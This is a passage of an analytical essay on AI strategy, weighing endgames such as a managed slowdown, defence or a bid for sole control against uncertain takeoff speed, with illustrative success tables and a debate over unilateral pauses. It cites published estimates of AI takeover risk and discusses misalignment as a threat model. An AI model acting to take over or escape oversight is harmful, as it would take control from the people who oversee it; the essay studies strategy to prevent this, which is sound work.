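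An intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says existing evidence is too limited for forecasting and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. More regular measurements would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or can independently complete software projects that last several weeks.

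The last stage of automation needs a stricter test. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. No company will try this, but it could estimate the slowdown from how often its projects stall while waiting for a person.

Economic totals can give a misleading impression of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth did.

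| Observation | Suggests a fast takeoff | Suggests a gradual one |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at a company whose chip supply has stopped growing | Keeps accelerating | Slows down |
| A repeat of METR's assessment | Well above twice the old pace | Still about twice, or less |
| Key parts of model training | AI does them without people | AI still needs people to choose and check |
| Estimated loss of pace without technical staff | Under 25% | Most of it |
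| Revenue growth at each company | Rises from year to year | Stays steady or falls |
| New physical technology | Several years' progress in one | Close to the old pace |

The first row is the most informative because it tests the software loop directly. The last row is the best guide to economic change, but its evidence might appear only after a takeoff inside the laboratories had finished.

Full automation in 2027 would be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, while its absence would be only mild evidence for a gradual one. Suppose Kokotajlo gives full automation in 2027 a 55% chance, and someone with Erdil's views gives it 5% (a made-up figure). A reader who starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right should become about 92% confident in Kokotajlo's view if it happens, but only about 68% confident in Erdil's if it doesn't.

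## How to choose an endgame when takeoff speed is unknown

Inspection schemes, protective technology and national AI projects can take years to set up, so work on them has to start before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. A planner has four main options: back the endgame that suits the most likely speed, pick one that works acceptably at any speed, decide in advance when to change course, or fund several endgames at once.

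### An example with two possible worlds

Suppose takeoff will be either fast or gradual, and let *q* be the probability that it is fast. The figures below are illustrative chances of success, and every success counts as equally good. (The made-up planner from earlier sections had different figures and also scored how good each endgame would be.)

| Endgame | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Overall chance |
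|---|---|---|---|
| Single power | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.10*q* |
| Defence | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.55*q* |
| Managed slowdown | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20*q* |

Defence has the highest chance of success if *q* is below about 0.43, a bid for sole control if *q* is above about 0.83, and the slowdown if *q* is in between. The slowdown isn't the best choice in either world, so two planners who each picked the best option for their own forecast, then argued about whose forecast was right, would never consider it.

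Choosing the endgame that suits the most likely takeoff speed works badly when the odds are close. A planner who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 49% chooses defence and has a 33% chance of success. At 51%, the same planner switches to a bid for sole control and has a 25% chance. Nobody can estimate the odds that precisely, yet the switch lowers the chance of success by eight points. A slowdown would have given about 35% in either case. The method works when one speed is much more likely than the other. For example, defence is the best choice at Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of a fast takeoff.

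A planner can avoid forecasting takeoff speed by picking an endgame that is tolerable at every speed. One rule is to pick the endgame with the best worst-case result. That is the slowdown, at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a single power and 0.05 for defence. Another is to pick the endgame with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. That is also the slowdown, at 0.15, compared with 0.25 for defence and 0.40 for a single power. But both rules ignore how likely each speed is. A planner who followed either one would still choose the slowdown if a fast takeoff were only 1% likely, and would give up about 15 points of success to guard against it.

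The slowdown's advantage also depends on its 0.25 chance in a fast world, a figure critics would dispute. At 0.15, the slowdown is the best choice only when *q* is between 0.60 and about 0.63, and at 0.10 it never is. Someone who thinks a verified deal between the United States and China is implausible can use the same method with a lower figure and reach a different answer.

### Changing course late

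A conditional plan starts with one endgame and names the evidence that would justify moving to another. Say the planner begins with defence and switches to a slowdown on seeing signs of a fast takeoff. Starting late lowers the slowdown's chance in the fast world from 0.25 to 0.20. If *w* is the chance of noticing the warning in time, the plan's overall chance of success at even odds is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × [0.20*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)] = 0.325 + 0.075*w*.

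A slowdown from the outset has a 0.35 chance of success, so starting with defence is better if the planner notices the warning more than a third of the time. That threshold is fairly low, but it rises quickly as a fast takeoff becomes more likely. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 60%, the planner has to notice the warning two-thirds of the time, and at 75% the two plans are only equal even if the planner always notices it.

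False alarms also increase how often the planner must notice real warnings. If takeoff is gradual and the planner mistakenly switches from defence to a late slowdown, the slowdown might succeed 40% of the time, compared with 60% for defence. If the chance of this mistake is one in five and the odds of a gradual takeoff are even, the planner has to notice real warnings at least 60% of the time.

The figure of 0.20 assumes that governments built an off switch beforehand. If a late slowdown without one succeeded only 10% of the time, waiting for a perfect warning would do only as well as slowing down early. The planner therefore has to do much of the work of a slowdown before knowing whether to slow down.

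Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have asked for plans of this kind. In a post written up by Rob Bensinger, they praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, though they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to each publish a plan, "possibly a branching one" if there were crucial uncertainties. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a newer plan for a responsible AI company in a world without a global deal. The roadmap includes notes on which decisions should change if events differ from the expected case, although its writers call it "a very rough draft".

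Choosing what should trigger a moratorium is difficult. The 2024 analysis that produced the grid of strategies suggests several triggers, including AI that can fully replace human scientists and the first human death that an unaligned AI causes deliberately. In a fast takeoff, waiting for AI that can replace scientists might leave only weeks to act, and a deliberate killing might not happen before a catastrophe. An earlier trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms.

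A planner could also begin with a slowdown and move to defence if takeoff looks gradual. If defence adopted late in a gradual world succeeds 55% of the time, this plan beats starting with defence whenever the two signals are equally reliable but imperfect, because missing the signal does less harm. But the signals probably aren't equally reliable, because when regulators are holding AI research back, it's hard to tell how fast it would have gone without them.

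### What it costs to switch

The 2024 analysis ranks these moves by difficulty. Cooperative development keeps the most options open, because governments can tighten its rules until they amount to a moratorium, or gather the leading companies into a national project. A race is much harder to leave, because by the time a government wants to stop, its rivals are racing too and have little reason to believe its promises.

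The Cold War fits this ranking reasonably well. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in the middle of an arms race, so leaving a race is possible, but it took them until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

The analysts think countries could move from a moratorium to cooperative development, as the report *A Narrow Path* proposes after a twenty-year halt, but that moving from a moratorium to a race seems infeasible. The claim about racing makes sense only if they mean a deliberate national strategy, because a race is one of the most likely results if a treaty collapses. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that countries racing after a collapse could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal.

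An attempted moratorium could slow careful developers more than careless ones. That would shrink the lead that cooperative development relies on, and the analysts think this could be much worse than never attempting a moratorium.

People also disagree about whether anyone could restart AI development after a halt. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely because people won't forget about something so valuable. Grace compares those who worry about it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. By contrast, wolajacy predicts a long slump after a pause.

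Both could be right, because a slump could ruin many companies and last twenty years without anyone losing the knowledge needed to start again. Twenty years is a short delay for a planner who wants security for centuries, but not for people with a disease that AI might have cured in that time.

### When hedges work against each other

Splitting effort among several endgames doesn't by itself improve the chance of success. With the same illustrative figures at even odds, putting all the effort into a slowdown gives a 0.35 chance. If half the effort gives half the chance of success, dividing it equally between defence and a slowdown gives an overall chance of about 0.30, assuming each can succeed independently of the other. A split is worthwhile when the first part of the effort put into each endgame does the most good. If half the effort gives 70% of the chance, the same split gives about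 0.40.

This assumes that the two efforts don't interfere, which is roughly true of air filters and treaties but not of a treaty and a race. On the same 70% assumption, a mixture of a slowdown and a bid for sole control gets 0.38, which still looks better than the slowdown alone. But if preparing for the race lowers the treaty's chance by more than about 15%, the mixture is worse. If it halves the treaty's chance, the mixture falls to 0.28.

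Preparing a secret national project as a fallback can undermine the treaty a government is trying to negotiate. The project needs hidden data centres and scientists who keep their work secret, while the treaty needs inspectors and published research. A government that offers inspections to other countries while expanding its project at home may sincerely regard the project as a fallback. But if its rival discovers the data centres, it can't tell whether that is true, and it has a strong reason to start a fallback of its own.

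The same thing happens among people who work on AI. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a group that sincerely wants to help humanity by building superintelligence safely. This group shares workplaces and friends with a second group, who want the status of building it first and have convinced themselves that they would be the safest people to do it. When asked to support a pause, even just by signing a statement, the second group finds reasons to refuse, and associating with them makes the first group more reluctant too.

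Convergence Analysis suggests looking first for work that helps with several endgames, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. If there is little such work, planners might do better to go "all in" on one endgame or a few compatible ones. Even raising public awareness may have a downside, though. In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous began arguing bitterly over whether one way of raising the alarm would ruin the fallback.

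### Alexander's case for a fallback

Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* in October. SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop building advanced AI, their employees should quit, and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict it, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument and then replies to it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

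Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he doesn't expect one. If he's right about the odds, much of humanity's chance of survival comes from a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead, then agree to pause among themselves when AI is about to become a dangerous superintelligence. They spend the pause making one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before careless companies catch up.

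A global pause needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to verify a deal, while the fallback needs people at the leading companies who care about alignment. If those people all resign, the fallback fails, and Alexander thinks a pause may become less likely too. He thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of assumptions, such as that alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions or that racing is simply wrong.

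The economics writer Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that monitoring and delay cost money, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he says, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.) He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, the lead that matters is the one companies will have in three years, and the leaders would have time to rebuild theirs after a short pause in 2026.

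Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best option but may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that the conflict is as sharp as Alexander thinks. A resignation that makes the news might help win a pause and also make the remaining companies more careful. It would be bad if every safety researcher left, but it doesn't follow that any particular one should stay. Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even the fallback, though he admits it's unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative.

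Buterin, whose own plan is defensive acceleration, objects that the fallback is still a race. He argues against it using an old essay in which Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Racing to build AI first is like violence in this respect, because every company that considers itself the responsible one has the same reason to do it. If every developer keeps this fallback as a hedge, each sees the others racing, and the pause they all say they prefer becomes less likely.

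*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander gave in answer. He argued that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. Similarly, countries should want a disarmament treaty, but none should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers the analogy of a militia in Mexico that arms itself to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would arrest the militia too.

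The analogies mostly restate what each side already believes. A careful AI company might destroy everything by accident, whereas Ukraine's army isn't likely to do that to Ukraine. But Pace's story includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander doubts such a government will exist.

In the abstract of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% in the most cooperative case, 45% when a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and 75% when hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort. Suppose the small team resigns in protest, and this leads either to the most cooperative case or to the one where hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort. Resigning then lowers the risk only if the protest has more than about a 44% chance of bringing about the most cooperative case.

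In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause to which Alexander's objection hardly applies. One company announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause to suit its teams, and moves people to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training. If a failed pause of this kind raises the risk only from 45% to 50% (an illustrative figure), the pause needs about a 12% chance of working to break even.

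Irving also points out that companies may be less willing to agree to this than to a simple pause. The company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence. Its rivals will also have trouble telling whether it would have stayed paused if they had joined.

### Published odds

One LessWrong writer has estimated how the contest between nuclear-armed states will end. The writer gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, so the chance of a single power surviving the transition is 17%. The other third is for the leading project trying for a balance among many powers, with a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance of a multipolar outcome is 25%. That leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe.

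In the two-world example at even odds, a bid for sole control also succeeds a quarter of the time. Defence succeeds only about a third of the time, less than half as often as in the forecast. Part of the difference comes from what the forecast counts as multipolar. In one of its stories, the nuclear powers merge all frontier AI work into a single project, whose superintelligence then shapes history according to their wishes. In another, one state wins outright and then gives everyone a roughly equal say. Bostrom would probably call the first a singleton, and the second begins with a decisive strategic advantage.

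States that choose to share power will mostly be ones that already trust each other enough for sharing to work, so the forecast doesn't show that moving every project from racing to sharing would raise the chance of survival from 42% to 75%. If a planner persuaded two hostile states to share power, their chance might be much lower than 75%.

The forecast doesn't include takeoff speed as an input, so it is of little use for choosing between hedges. It also treats a global moratorium as a delay of a few decades at most. It counts any outcome that avoids catastrophe as a "success", even though the writer thinks a single power is more likely to turn into a stable dictatorship. The inputs are personal guesses, and small changes to them affect the result. For example, if the leading project were equally likely to try for either outcome, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 50%.

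Greenblatt's figures include a probability for each level of cooperation, and a table from Charbel Raphael gives a total takeover risk of about 38%. The 38% isn't directly comparable with the 58% figure, which covers every way humanity could be destroyed or disempowered. The table also doesn't separate risk by takeoff speed.

Risk estimates differ widely even for the most cooperative plans. Greenblatt puts the takeover risk at 7%. Kokotajlo, according to Rodriguez and Cox, puts the chance of total catastrophe under *AI 2040*'s Plan A at roughly 15%, and Lifland's figures for the same plan imply a 28% chance of takeover. The estimates vary this much even though two of these people wrote the plan together. A planner should test a choice against the whole range before relying on a five-percentage-point difference between two endgames.

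### Planning for the world where effort matters

Some people choose which world to prepare for by asking where their work would change the outcome most. Forethought recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and its "leverage", meaning the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline is the real one. The same approach works for takeoff speed. If extra work on inspections would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points in a gradual world and two in a fast one, it does more expected good in the gradual world unless a fast takeoff is at least five times as likely.

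For a choice between endgames, the expected-value calculation already includes leverage. In the two-world example, choosing a slowdown over defence raises the chance of success by 0.20 in a fast world and lowers it by 0.15 in a gradual one. Because the choice makes a somewhat bigger difference in the fast world, the slowdown becomes the better option once that world's probability passes 43%, rather than 50%. Giving the fast world extra weight on top of this would count leverage twice.

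Forethought thinks the common assumption that short timelines have the most leverage overlooks major considerations on the other side. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that people have neglected how good the future would be under short and long timelines. This matters because preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world that survives is better.

*Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict closely when advanced AI will arrive, and that this uncertainty matters more for a community's combined work than for any one person's. Individuals can specialise as long as the community covers the range of possible dates. One reader replied that they would still favour work aimed at short timelines, because it usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives soon. This seems right for securing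 models against theft or building an off switch, but not for a national race, which a government might start because it expects AI in two years and then be unable to stop for twenty.

The case that contributes most to the total risk isn't always the one where work reduces risk most. More than half of Greenblatt's 38% total takeover risk comes from the case with a small team inside a company. The paper recommends working mainly on that case and the next most cooperative one, where the takeover risk is 20%. On these figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the small-team case to the 20% case lowers the total risk by 0.25 points, while moving it to the most cooperative case, a global deal, lowers it by 0.38 points. Work on a global deal is therefore the better choice unless moving a point of probability to that case is more than about one and a half times as hard.

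### When the world fits neither description

All four methods can go wrong if takeoff mixes fast and gradual progress. AI might improve slowly for four years and then very quickly, or transform software research while robots stay clumsy. A government might also only partly join a treaty while thieves steal a company's best model. A commenter in an online discussion of takeoff speeds compared planning for the simple cases to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Someone with separate plans for fast and slow takeoff may have no plan that works for what actually happens. A single plan that works in several simple cases has a better chance of working in a complicated one.

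This is a strong objection to betting on the most likely takeoff speed, and a fairly strong one to conditional plans. A trigger designed to distinguish two simple scenarios may be ambiguous in a third, and officials could spend the critical months debating whether it had been met. It would help to use simpler conditions, such as "stop if inspectors lose track of more than 5% of the chips," which don't require anyone to classify the takeoff.

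The objection favours the managed slowdown only up to a point. The slowdown does fairly well in both worlds in the example, but one person made up both sets of figures, so they could share the same mistake. A real slowdown could also fail, because it needs working inspections, honest regulators and two governments that stay committed for years. Whether a plan works for the same reason in each simple case matters more than how many cases it passes. For example, cutting the computing power that companies use to automate AI research slows progress whether takeoff would have lasted six months or six years, although the benefit is smaller if progress depends mostly on new ideas.

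A less ambitious answer is to keep a playbook instead of a plan: a set of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed, even if everyone neglects the others. Examples include better security at AI companies, faster vaccine development and more reliable tests for deception. A country can adopt any of them without first agreeing on an endgame. But a playbook doesn't settle who may build superintelligence or who could stop them, and some decisions, such as whether to start a national race, are hard to carry out only in part.
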